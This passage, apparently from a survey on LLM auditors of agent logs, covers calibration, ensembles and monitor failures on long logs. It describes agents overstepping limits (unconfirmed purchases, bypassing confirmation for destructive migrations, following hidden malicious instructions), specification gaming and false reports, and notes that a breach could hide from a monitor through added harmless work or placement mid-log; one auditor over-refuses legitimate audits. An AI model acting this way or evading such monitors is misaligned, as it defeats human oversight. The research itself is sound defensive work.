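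GPT-5.2 was not trained on ATBench, unlike the other auditors in the table, so its poor result is weaker evidence than it seems. It may have applied a different definition of "unsafe". It is also not entirely clear what TRACES learned. The pattern most strongly linked to unsafe runs was a tool returning an irrelevant web page and the agent carrying on anyway. Li and colleagues interpret this as a meaningful sign of failure, but it could also be a quirk of the test logs, which are synthetic.

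The score can rise before an agent does something wrong, but it can also rise when the agent is behaving properly. In one run, it rose sharply when the agent stored a person's contact details in a customer database, four steps before the agent created a $129.99 checkout that nobody had confirmed. In another, it jumped when the agent looked up a payee, even though the agent was properly checking an invoice before sending a reminder.

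### Borrowing another model's token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and a low probability can be a sign of doubt. Companies that sell access to closed models usually hide these numbers. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, get a substitute from a second, open model, which reads the same context and the agent's proposed tool call. They take four kinds of reading from it:

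- The verdict is the probability that the second model answers "yes" when asked whether the call is correct.
- Teacher forcing measures how likely the second model finds the exact values in the call, such as a date or a file name.
- Request-PMI measures how much more likely those values become once the model has seen the user's request.
- Tool-choice competition measures whether the model prefers the agent's tool to similar ones.

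Request-PMI is log P(call | everything) − log P(call | everything except the request). Suppose the second model gives a file name a probability of 0.20 with the request and 0.01 without it. The score, using natural logarithms, is about 3, so the request strongly supports that name. A default value such as "page 1" might have a probability of 0.9 either way, so its score would be 0.

Each reading was scored on how well it separated correct calls from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best-known comparison used a large open model on 139 solutions to hard coding problems, and the verdict scored 0.825 while the agent's own stated confidence scored 0.598. Across 2,439 items from five other datasets, a smaller model's verdict beat the agent's stated confidence by only 0.022.

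Another common substitute is to ask the agent the same question several times and see whether its answer changes. This worked badly for two agents that repeated the same call 94% to 96% of the time, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to 0.77 for the second model's readings. For agents that varied their answers more, repetition scored 0.76 to 0.81, and the new method had no clear advantage.

A side experiment by Zhao and colleagues may be the most useful result for anyone building an LLM auditor. They kept the model and question the same but read the probability of the verdict token instead of asking for a confidence from 0 to 100. The score rose by between 0.09 and 0.18 on five of six datasets. The token probability apparently contains more information about the model's uncertainty than its stated confidence does.

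No single reading works in every case. The verdict scored 0.517, close to chance, on calls that lacked a required value. Teacher forcing can rate a wrong call as less risky than a correct one, because a default value may be more likely than the unusual value the user wanted. Auditors have to check the direction of its score on labelled examples before using it.

Computing a score takes roughly 0.12 to 0.16 seconds per call with a 14-billion-parameter model, and operators can use the scores to choose which calls a person reviews. Accepting only the highest-scoring half of calls raised accuracy among accepted calls by 0.05 on one function-calling benchmark and 0.16 on another. The researchers also showed the score to the agent itself. Success on shell-command tasks rose from 39.9% to 51.8%, and showing the agent random numbers instead did not produce a comparable gain. On AppWorld, a set of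 coding tasks in simulated apps, success rose from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers produced just as large a gain.

This "confidence" is closer to a probability, and it measures correctness rather than harm. In the invented log, the second request at record 5 is a well-formed call that fetches data the task needs. It could score well because the warning on the file arrives only with the result. Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to actions whose correctness one can judge by reading them.

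### A score with a separate confidence value

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), a project of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, divides the audit of a finished log into ten modules, such as planning, memory, tool choice and security. Each module returns a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more trustworthy, and a separate confidence from 0 to 100. The confidence depends on how well fixed checks, a comparison of meanings and LLM judges agree.

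The overall score is a weighted average of the ten module scores. If security, faithfulness to tool results or consistency of execution scores 29.9 or less, the overall score cannot exceed 30. Suppose security, which has a weight of 0.08, scores 10 and the other nine modules score 95. The average is 0.92 × 95 + 0.08 × 10 = 88.2, but the cap lowers the overall score to 30.

Five models each attempted nine tasks once. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.1, GPT-5 80.6, Sarvam 105B 57.6, Llama 3.3 70B 45.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 22.6. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every run, so these figures need caution. The scores do not always match AgentAudit's verdicts. On an email task with a hidden malicious instruction, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 but received the label for knowingly carrying out such an instruction. GPT-5 scored 30 and received the label for avoiding harm through incompetence.

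The published results include no confidence values, so nobody can tell from them whether low confidence predicts mistakes. Agreement between methods is also an imperfect measure of confidence. If the log had omitted the refusal in record 3, every check could have found nothing wrong.

### Combining ratings across records

An auditor that rates each record must combine the ratings into a score for the run. It could take the highest rating, the average, or a running count of the records that reach some severity threshold. The table compares these methods for four invented runs, with severity ratings from 0 to 10. For the seven-record log, the ratings cover only records 2 to 7, because record 1 is the user's.

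| Run | Ratings | Maximum | Mean | Records rated 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven-record log | 0, 0, 1, 3, 2, 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| The same log, then 54 harmless records | The same, then 54 zeros | 3 | 0.15 | 3 |
| A deleted database | 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 | 9 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Sixty small overcharges | Sixty ones | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose each measure has its own threshold for flagging a run: 3 for the maximum, 1.5 for the mean and 3 for the count. The maximum catches every run except the overcharges, because no single overcharge is serious. The mean misses both the overcharges and the longer version of the seven-record log. An agent could hide a breach from it by doing a lot of harmless work afterwards. The extra work doesn't affect the count, but the count misses the deleted database, the worst of the four. Lowering the score a record needs to be counted from 2 to 1 would catch the overcharges,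 but it would also count every minor oddity in a harmless run.

The choice also affects when the log is flagged. In the seven-record log, the maximum reaches its threshold at record 5, before the agent uses the file, while the mean and the count reach theirs only at record 7.

The maximum is fast but prone to false flags. If an auditor wrongly gives 1% of harmless records a high rating, and its mistakes are independent, then a harmless run of 100 records has a 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, chance of getting at least one high rating. Requiring three high ratings before flagging a run cuts the chance of a false flag to about 8%. But an auditor that misjudges one record will probably misjudge similar ones, so requiring three may help less than this.

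None of these formulas can recover a harm that the individual ratings missed. An auditor that saw each record alone would rate the false report in record 7 as 0. In a similar test, Li and colleagues replaced their running summary with separate scores for each step and pooled the highest ones. The share of unsafe runs caught on ATBench fell from 91.9% to 61.6%, but the precision of early alarms rose from 75.9% to 95.8%.

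Even the running summary missed one harm that built up slowly. A user told an agent to ignore credit limits, and the agent ran repeated company audits, paid for image searches, generated 10,000 artificial profiles and rendered an elaborate visualisation. The TRACES score stayed low throughout because each call looked valid. A program that added up the credits spent might have done better.

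## Whether an auditor's scores are calibrated

If an auditor's probabilities are calibrated, about 80% of the runs it scores at 0.8 are harmful. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) points out that calibration depends on the mix of runs as well as on the auditor, so the same auditor can be calibrated for one company's logs and badly miscalibrated for another's.

Language models often give poorly calibrated probabilities about agents. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their own chance of success, and some that succeeded 22% of the time estimated 77%. The estimates were best calibrated when the researchers framed the assessment as a search for bugs.

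### Measuring the error in a probability

The invented auditor in the table scored 100 runs, 31 of them harmful. It used only three scores, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Score | Runs | Harmful runs | Share harmful | Gap between score and share | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 9 | 15% | 0.05 | 7.8 |

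The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of runs in each group. Here it is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.09.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the auditor's score for a run and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the run was harmful and 0 if it was harmless. In the top row, the 14 harmful runs contribute 0.01 each and the six harmless runs 0.81 each, for a total of 5.0. The three rows add up to 17.8 over 100 runs, so the Brier score is 0.178. A perfect auditor would have a Brier score of 0, and one that always answered 0.5 would have 0.25.

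The expected calibration error can be misleading on its own. An auditor that scored every run 0.31 would have an error of zero, since 31% of the runs are harmful, but it would be useless for finding the harmful ones. Its Brier score would be 0.214, which is correctly worse than 0.178. The expected calibration error also depends on how the analyst groups the scores. Merging the bottom two rows lowers it from 0.09 to 0.05, because scores that are too high in one row offset scores that are too low in the other. Afrin and Shihab therefore rely mainly on the Brier score and on log loss, a similar measure that penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

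### Measuring the error in a severity score

A severity score has no frequency to match, so researchers compare it with reference scores from people or from a more careful procedure. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the two sets of scores, in points on the scale. For n runs with no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a run's ranks in the two sets.

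| Run | Reference | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean absolute error | | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Suppose a reviewer reads every run that scores 7 or above. Auditor A, also invented, ranks the runs perfectly but scores them all below 7, so the reviewer reads none of them, although runs 4 and 5 both deserve attention. Auditor B scores only those two at 7 or above. If the reviewer has time for only one run, auditor A is the better choice because it correctly ranks run 5 first, while auditor B ranks run 4 first.

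Real models can differ as much as these two auditors do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with the human grades were all between 0.47 and 0.56, which makes the models look almost interchangeable, but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average.

Improving the ranking can make the scores less well calibrated. *STARS* (2026) describes a risk scorer for the add-on skills that agents use. The settings that brought more high-risk cases to reviewers could also worsen calibration and make thresholds less reliable.

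### Apollo Research's test of 16 models

In July 2026, Apollo Research published a test of 16 models as auditors of coding agents. It took real coding sessions, some its own and some from the public dataset SWE-chat, and had a language model insert a failure at a chosen severity. A filter removed implausible runs, such as those with a tool result but no matching tool call, leaving 2,904.

The failures were of five types: exposed credentials, ignored instructions, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, and a broader group of safety and security problems. Each auditor received the whole log with a rubric for one type and rated severity from 1 to 10. It was not told what the specific failure was, where it was or how severe it was meant to be.

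Among single models, Opus 4.8 ranked the runs best, with a correlation of 0.90, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest mean absolute error, at 0.90 points. Averaging their scores gave a correlation of 0.91 and an error of 0.85. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to the average raised the correlation to 0.92, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro in its place lowered the error to 0.82.

These gains are small relative to their cost. The trio with Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $0.89 per run, about twice as much as Opus 4.8 alone. Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning costs $0.19 and still reached a correlation of 0.89 and an error of 0.96. An average error of almost a point also matters near a threshold, since a run with a reference score of 7 could easily get a 6.

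The models' errors varied by type of failure, which the pooled figures don't show. Nearly every model did better on deletions than on the other types, and most did worst on ignored instructions. A single model's error could differ by as much as 0.9 points between types.

The models also differed in how they scored violations, even within the Gemini family. Gemini 2.5 Flash often scored violations as if they were production incidents, whatever the context. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to treat anything the user had not explicitly forbidden as acceptable, including an agent's bypassing of human confirmation for a destructive database migration. Claude models usually identified a violation but scored it much lower when the work looked local or internal, or when the agent had only planned the action. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lowered their scores least for violations, though their scores were still at or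 below the reference on average. A threshold of 7 therefore means something different for each model, and a company that changes models without adjusting the threshold also changes which actions exceed it.

### When extended reasoning helps

Turning on extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it writes its answer, raised the small models' rank correlations by 0.06 to 0.09. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.69 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.67.

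The largest models gained much less. Opus 4.8's correlation rose by 0.012. Its error fell by 0.12 from 1.00, which would put it at 0.88, probably about level with GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5's error fell by 0.05, at an extra cost of $0.10 per run.

Apollo Research suspects that extended reasoning adds little because its prompt already makes the auditor write out its reasoning in set steps. Its later study of monitoring prompts supports this explanation. With the full prompt, setting extended reasoning to high raised the average error by about 0.02 points, which is small enough to be noise. When Apollo Research removed the whole procedure from the prompt, the error rose by 0.330 without extended reasoning but by only 0.062 with the high setting. Extended reasoning can therefore make up for most of the accuracy lost without a detailed prompt, but a company that already has such a prompt has little reason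 to pay for extended reasoning as well.

### Two runs that divided the models

In one run, a user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent ran the full production pipeline. This made hard-to-reverse changes to production data and incurred charges for outside services. The reference severity was 8, although Apollo Research considers a 7 equally defensible.

In another run, an agent committed a website token to a configuration file. The token is a short code that identifies a site to an outside service, and the agent correctly noted that tokens of this type are publicly visible by design. The reference severity was only 2.

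| Model | Production pipeline | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

Sonnet 4.6 gave both runs a 2 and GPT-5.5 gave both a 7, so neither model's scores separated a serious incident from a trivial one. Sonnet 4.6 identified that the agent had overstepped in the pipeline run but discounted the violation because the fix was correct, the pipeline finished without errors and the system was internal. The GPT models acknowledged that the token gave little access but still weighed its exposure heavily. The small GPT-5.4 Nano, which is not in the table, gave the token an 8 after constructing a worst-case scenario.

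Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the reference over the two runs, but two runs are a poor basis for choosing a model. Apollo Research advises against using Gemini as the only auditor.

The three models with the best combined ranking, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, give average scores of 6 for the pipeline and 3.7 for the token. The order is right, but both averages are closer to the middle of the scale than they should be. With a threshold of 7, the trio would miss the production incident.

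### The limits of the reference scores

Language models produced the reference scores in stages, using details of the inserted failure. They scored each run, then reviewed and corrected the scores. Apollo Research adjusted this process until the results matched the researchers' own judgement in 99 of 100 runs they reviewed by hand.

Taking reference scores from several models is more careful than relying on one, but it is still circular, as Apollo Research acknowledges. An auditor scores well by agreeing with other models, so if they all make the same mistake, it counts as a correct answer. The correlation of 0.90 therefore does not show that Opus 4.8 would agree as well with experienced security engineers. Comparisons between auditor models are safer, but they could still favour models related to those that produced the reference scores.

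The inserted failures also make the test unlike everyday auditing. Apollo Research chose how many failures of each type and severity to include, and the average error depends on that mix. Only 45 of the 2,904 runs had a reference severity of 10, so the study provides little evidence about catastrophes. Each auditor was told which type of failure to look for, so a company that wanted to check for all five types would need to run the auditor five times on every log, which would cost about $2.10 per log with Opus 4.8.

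The ensemble figures are probably a little too good, because Apollo Research picked the best combinations using the same runs it reports results on. Sixteen models can form 560 trios, and the best of them will usually score well partly by luck. With 2,904 runs, the effect of luck is probably small, but the difference between 0.90 and 0.92 is small too. Choosing the trio on half of the runs and testing it on the rest would have shown whether the difference was due to luck.

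### Why a second model helps more than a second try

Averaging a model's scores over repeated readings of the same log reduces the error that varies between readings (noise) but not the error that stays constant (bias). Suppose a model's scores for the production-pipeline run have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of 25 scores would have a standard deviation of only 0.2, but it would still be about 5, three points below the reference score.

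Apollo Research found that repeated scoring barely reduced the average error of most models. The largest models improved least because their repeated scores hardly varied. Using a different model for the second call worked better than using the same one in almost all cases. Sunkavalli likewise found that averaging repeated essay grades made them more stable but no more accurate.

Different models have different biases, which partly cancel. How well they cancel depends on the correlation between the models' errors. If each of m models has errors with variance s², and every pair of models has the same correlation r, then

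variance of the average error = s²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m

The formula comes from the variance of the summed errors, which is the total of m variances of s² and m(m − 1) covariances of rs². Averaging the errors divides this total by m². The table sets s² to 1.

| Models averaged | Variance if r = 0.78 | Variance if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
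| No limit | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The 0.78 is the highest correlation that Apollo Research found between the errors of two Claude models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were almost as close, at 0.76. The 0.3 is an invented figure for less closely related models. The typical size of an error is the square root of the variance, so averaging three models reduces it by about 8% at a correlation of 0.78 and by 27% at 0.3. Averaging two models at 0.3 reduces the error more than averaging any number at 0.78. Asking a very consistent model again gains almost nothing, because r is close to 1. The formula covers only errors that vary from run to run, so if every model scores every run a point too low, the average will also be a point too low.

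The formula uses the correlation between auditors' errors, which is usually lower than the correlation between their scores because good auditors agree when a run is plainly serious or plainly harmless. But the scores from Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had a rank correlation of 0.93, higher than any model's correlation with the reference, so the two models probably share some mistakes.

Models from different companies may also share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on short questions, mostly about whether one sentence follows from another. The reference answers came from 100 human labels per question, so this test avoids the circularity of Apollo Research's. On the main dataset, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A panel of m models with average error correlation r is worth m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent votes,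 which is the inverse of the variance formula with s² set to 1. For this panel, that gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2.

Pairs of models from the same family were only 0.047 more correlated than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Their majority vote beat the best single model on only one of three datasets, by 0.2 percentage points.

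Apollo Research's results are a better guide to auditing agents than Kohli's, because Apollo Research averaged severity scores for long logs, while Kohli used mostly older models and combined categories by vote. Kohli's results are still a good reason for a company to measure how correlated two auditors' errors are on its own labelled logs before paying for the second, since auditors from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes.

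### Correcting scores with labelled runs

The simplest correction is to move the threshold. In the table of invented severity scores, lowering auditor A's threshold from 7 to 4 makes it flag exactly the right runs. This correction uses the labels to choose the threshold but leaves the scores wrong.

A fitted curve also corrects the scores. One common type, Platt scaling, converts a probability s to its log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), multiplies this by a number a, adds a number b and converts the result back to a probability. For the auditor with 100 runs, a = 0.6 and b = −0.4 turn scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 into 0.71, 0.40 and 0.15. These nearly match the observed shares of 70%, 40% and 15%, and the Brier score falls from 0.178 to 0.167. A simpler version, temperature scaling, only divides the log-odds by a number.

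Severity scores need other methods. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) fits a separate curve to each model's scores, because some models score consistently higher or lower than people do. It uses isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases as the original score rises. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) instead matches the distribution of the auditor's scores to the distribution of people's ratings. If people rate 10% of cases at 8 or above, the auditor's highest 10% of scores become 8 or above. This would turn auditor A's scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which match people's ratings exactly.

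Auditor A is easy to correct because its ranking was already perfect. A curve that always rises leaves the runs in the same order, so it cannot help an auditor that fails to separate harmful runs from harmless ones. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared models' scores with workers' ratings and used isotonic regression to reduce the average bias to 0.003 or less. But the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, and giving every case the same fixed score removed the average bias about as well. Buyers of a "calibrated" auditor therefore also need to know how well it ranks runs.

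Labels can also be used to correct an overall rate without correcting any individual score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) examines this use. Suppose an auditor flags 12.5% of runs and, measured against human labels, has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The share of harmful runs is then (0.125 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 10%.

### How many labels a correction needs

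Studies of other judging tasks found that even 16 to 100 labels can make a difference. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-graded essays were enough to remove most of the correctable error. In the worst case, the share of essays wrongly scored below the pass mark fell from 56% to 10%.

Afrin and Shihab asked eight small models for the probability that an answer was correct, on eight tasks ranging from arithmetic to programming. The original probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Temperature scaling with only 16 labels from the task itself lowered the score by 0.171 on average and raised it in only 9% of cases. Each case had just 24 test items, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

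*NEXUS* (2026) fits a Platt curve to its risk scores for agents using 60 labelled records, and chooses its thresholds using 63 others. It reports an expected calibration error of 0.013, but with so few records, an error that small could be partly luck.

A panel of auditors needs more labels, because choosing the models, fitting the correction and checking the result each require separate labels. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) combined the answers of seven models using either a simple formula, such as a weighted average, or a table with an entry for every pattern of answers. The formula had a lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11. Seven yes-or-no auditors can produce 128 patterns, so 100 labels would leave many entries in the table empty.

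The evidence that large panels need few labels is weaker. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) reports that 75 labels were enough to calibrate a panel of 104 models. Li also argues for keeping weak models, since one that is wrong 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, once labels have shown that it is usually wrong. The argument is sound if the models' errors are independent, but the results look too good. On one benchmark, the panel was right 73.9% of the time before calibration. Its log loss afterwards was 0.016, which means it typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 98%. Rescaling could hardly achieve that unless nearly all the correct answers had the same label.

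Labelling agent logs also takes a lot of work. For *ScopeJudge* (2026), five graders each labelled all 4,897 tool calls in 100 runs, nearly 24,500 judgements in total. Only 7.7% of the calls were violations, so a random sample of 60 calls would contain about five. That is too few to show how an auditor scores violations, and harms are often even rarer.

### When a correction stops working

A curve fitted on one kind of task may make scores worse on another. When Afrin and Shihab applied a Platt curve fitted on one task to a different task, the Brier score got worse in 34% of cases. They contrast this with 9% for temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task, but that comparison changes the type of curve as well as the labels. The new labels reduced the figure from 34% to 12% with Platt scaling and from 13% to 9% with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling was much safer to carry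 over, presumably because it has only one parameter to fit.

Platt curves fitted on other tasks may harm better auditors more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with better probabilities than the small models, and these curves worsened its Brier score by 0.052 on average. Using sixteen labels from the task being audited improved the score by the same amount. This evidence comes from only one model, so it is suggestive at best.

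No method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two tasks that look identical to the auditor. A quarter of the answers are correct in one task and three quarters in the other, so any single probability the auditor gives must be wrong by at least 0.25 on one of them.

Operators also need to reset the threshold after fitting a curve. In another test, Afrin and Shihab fitted a Platt curve to improve the probabilities. The curve lowered many of the scores, but they kept the rule of accepting answers that scored 0.5 or more. The share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss from the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

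A correction to an auditor's scores may no longer hold if the auditor's model or prompt changes, even when the task stays the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average grade shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Rewording the rubric changed the order of the models from harsh to lenient considerably in English but only a little in Portuguese.

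Grading the same 20 essays with the old and new models was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. Whenever a company updates its auditor, it could score the same old logs with both versions, and 20 runs would cost about $8 with Opus 4.8. This check only detects changes in the auditor. If agents begin to fail in new ways, the old logs will not contain those failures, and the company will need newly labeled logs.

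## How long logs and rare harms mislead an auditor

When harm is rare, most of an auditor's flags can be wrong even if its error rates are good. The invented auditor described earlier has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. When 100 of 1,000 runs were harmful, 80 of its 125 flags were right. Suppose it reads 100,000 runs instead, and 100 are still harmful. It still catches 80 of them, but it also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless runs, which is 4,995, so only 80 of its 5,075 flags are right.

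| Share of runs that are harmful | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |

Reviewing the 5,075 flags at 45 minutes each would take about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. That is nearly 48 hours for each harmful run found.

The general formula is

right flags / false flags = (harmful runs / harmless runs) × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

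For half the flags to be right, the left side must equal 1. If the auditor catches 80% of the 100 harmful runs in 100,000, its false-positive rate must then be 0.80 × 100/99,900, or about 0.08%. That is about one harmless run in 1,250, and about 62 times lower than 5%. If raising the threshold to reach that rate also reduced the share of harmful runs caught to 40%, the false-positive rate would have to fall further, to about 0.04%.

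Such a low rate is also hard to demonstrate. An auditor would have to read about 3,740 harmless runs without a single false flag to show with 95% confidence that its false-flag rate is below 0.08%. Few of the tests described so far include that many harmless runs.

### Trading misses for false alarms

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error for 22 models. Its 3,010 samples came in pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless sample for the same task. The harmful samples were of three types: breaches of safety rules or permissions, answers that gave in to a misleading hint, and specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole to look successful without doing the task. Most samples were answers, code or reasoning, so they were much shorter than the logs of a working agent.

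The best models missed fewer than 10% of the harmful samples, and the worst missed about 70%. Models that missed fewer tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. The relationship is fairly loose, and many models did worse than another model on both rates. A company might therefore reduce both by switching models, whereas moving one model's threshold lowers one rate but raises the other.

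When asked to quote evidence for its verdict, the auditor missed fewer breaches of safety rules, but false alarms rose sharply, perhaps because a model that has to find a suspicious passage will usually find one. Quoting evidence helped little with misleading hints, whose influence may be spread over a whole answer.

Yang, Hu and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to be an auditor. Training on safety breaches in code cut its miss rate for that type from 59% to 0%, with false alarms on only 3% of harmless samples. But it then missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on misleading hints reduced misses almost everywhere, but the model flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless samples. After training on all 153,581 available samples, it missed 70% of unseen specification gaming, up from 49% before any training.

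When one run in 1,000 is harmful, even the 3% false-positive rate would be about 30 times too high for half the flags to be right. The samples were probably also easier than real cases, because the researchers kept an example of specification gaming only if two experts agreed on it. This removes the borderline cases that an auditor would meet in practice.

### Suspicion in long logs

An auditor tested on short logs may do much worse on long ones. In *Paranoid Monitors*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) started with runs in which an agent reads a user's email and pays what she owes her friends. They added ordinary email and file searches to make some logs longer than 50,000 tokens. Each run had a harmless version and a harmful one, and the only difference was a violation such as paying the wrong person. The auditor read the whole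 log and rated its suspicion from 1 to 5.

The suspicion gap is the average suspicion score of the harmful runs minus that of the harmless ones. If harmful runs average 3.9 and harmless runs 2.1, the gap is 1.8. A gap of 0 means that the two averages are equal, and a negative gap means that the harmless runs scored higher on average.

According to the paper's abstract, standard auditors gave harmless runs higher scores than harmful ones once the logs exceeded 30,000 tokens. The body of the paper makes a weaker claim, that the gap shrinks to about zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the longest logs. There is therefore better evidence that the gap disappears in long logs than that it reverses. The longer logs also differed in content. For three of the four kinds of violation, filler made up about half of each log above 30,000 tokens, but a much smaller share of most shorter logs.

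### Extracting facts before judging them

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues propose splitting the audit into two stages. A first model reads the full log and extracts the relevant facts into a short list, called a ledger, without judging them. A second model receives only the ledger, compares it with the safety rules and gives the suspicion score.

For the invented seven-record log, the ledger might contain five facts:

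- The user allowed public pages only (record 1).
- The site refused a request (record 3).
- A second request returned a file marked "not for publication" (record 5).
- The agent used the file's figures (record 6).
- The agent described all figures as public (record 7).

The second model would need only these lines to find the violation, even if thousands of harmless records lay between them. But it could not recover anything the first model left out. If the first model's instructions covered only payments, the ledger would be empty.

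With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap in logs longer than 50,000 tokens widened from about 0 to more than 1.5 for most kinds of violation. All seven Claude models tested improved at detecting that an agent had ignored a restriction. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest, improved little on the harder kinds of violation, despite the abstract's claim of a recovery for every model.

It is not clear how much of the gain comes from having two stages. The researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, specifying what the first model should look for. The standard auditor had a general prompt, which even included an instruction to treat actions without explicit authorisation as not suspicious. A fairer comparison would have given the same specific instructions to a one-stage auditor.

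Claude Haiku 4.5 also refused to assess some runs, apparently because it treated the audit as a request to help with financial crime. For one kind of violation, it refused every log shorter than 40,000 tokens and at least 80% of the longer ones. Building the ledger from neutral requests for facts avoided these refusals, but the neutral wording sometimes hid how serious the pattern was, and the second model then scored it too low.

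### Dangerous actions that auditors overlook

Coding agents' logs often exceed 500,000 tokens. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, preprint, May 2026) tested auditors on logs of this size. When a subtly dangerous action came after 800,000 tokens of harmless work, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed it 2 to 30 times more often than when they saw it without the preceding work. These multiples are hard to interpret without the original miss rates, since a thirtyfold increase could be from 1% to 30% and a twofold increase from 40% to 80%.

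The auditors did worst when the dangerous action was in the middle of the log. With 500,000 tokens before the action and 100,000 after it, one model without extended reasoning caught only 5% of cases. Extended reasoning made it much less prone to this problem. Auditing the run at several points also helped, because a dangerous action is easier to notice while it is recent. Reminders after each tool call helped the auditors find obvious attacks but not subtle ones in the middle of a long log.

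Both papers find that auditors become worse at separating harmful runs from harmless ones as logs grow, but Yang, Muhamed and colleagues emphasise false alarms, while Martin and Roger measured misses. The results may be compatible, because neither experiment rules out the error the other paper reports. The suspicion gap stays the same if every score rises by one point, so a gap of zero does not show whether harmless runs score too high or harmful runs score too low. Martin and Roger adjusted their prompts to keep false flags below 2% on clean logs, but they did not measure that rate precisely.

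Suppose an auditor flags any run with a risk score above 3, and in short logs harmful runs average 4 and harmless runs average 2. If both averages move to 3.5 in long logs, the auditor will flag most runs. If both move to 2.5, it will miss most of the harmful ones. The gap between the averages is zero in both cases, so an operator can't use it to tell which error is more common and has to measure the rates of false alarms and missed harmful runs at each log length.

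Long runs may also be harder to audit for reasons unrelated to a language model's attention. *StepShield* (2026) measured the early-intervention rate, which is how often an auditor catches a rogue agent soon enough to step in. An LLM auditor's rate fell from 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20 steps. A static analyser's rate fell proportionally more, from 0.34 to 0.18, even though it does not lose track of earlier steps.

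*StepShield* also varied how many earlier steps the LLM auditor could see. The rate was 0.52 with only the current step, 0.59 with five earlier steps and 0.55 with all of them. The difference between the last two is small, but the five-step window was also faster, taking 510 milliseconds instead of 850. But a window can cut off essential records. At record 7 of the invented log, the five previous records do not include record 1, which contains the user's instructions, so the auditor would need to see those instructions at every step.

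Models differ greatly in how well they audit long logs. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models on synthetic logs of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short logs did barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short logs did not predict the drop. Average performance across the seven models declined smoothly as logs got longer, but no individual model followed that pattern.

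### Harm that no single log shows

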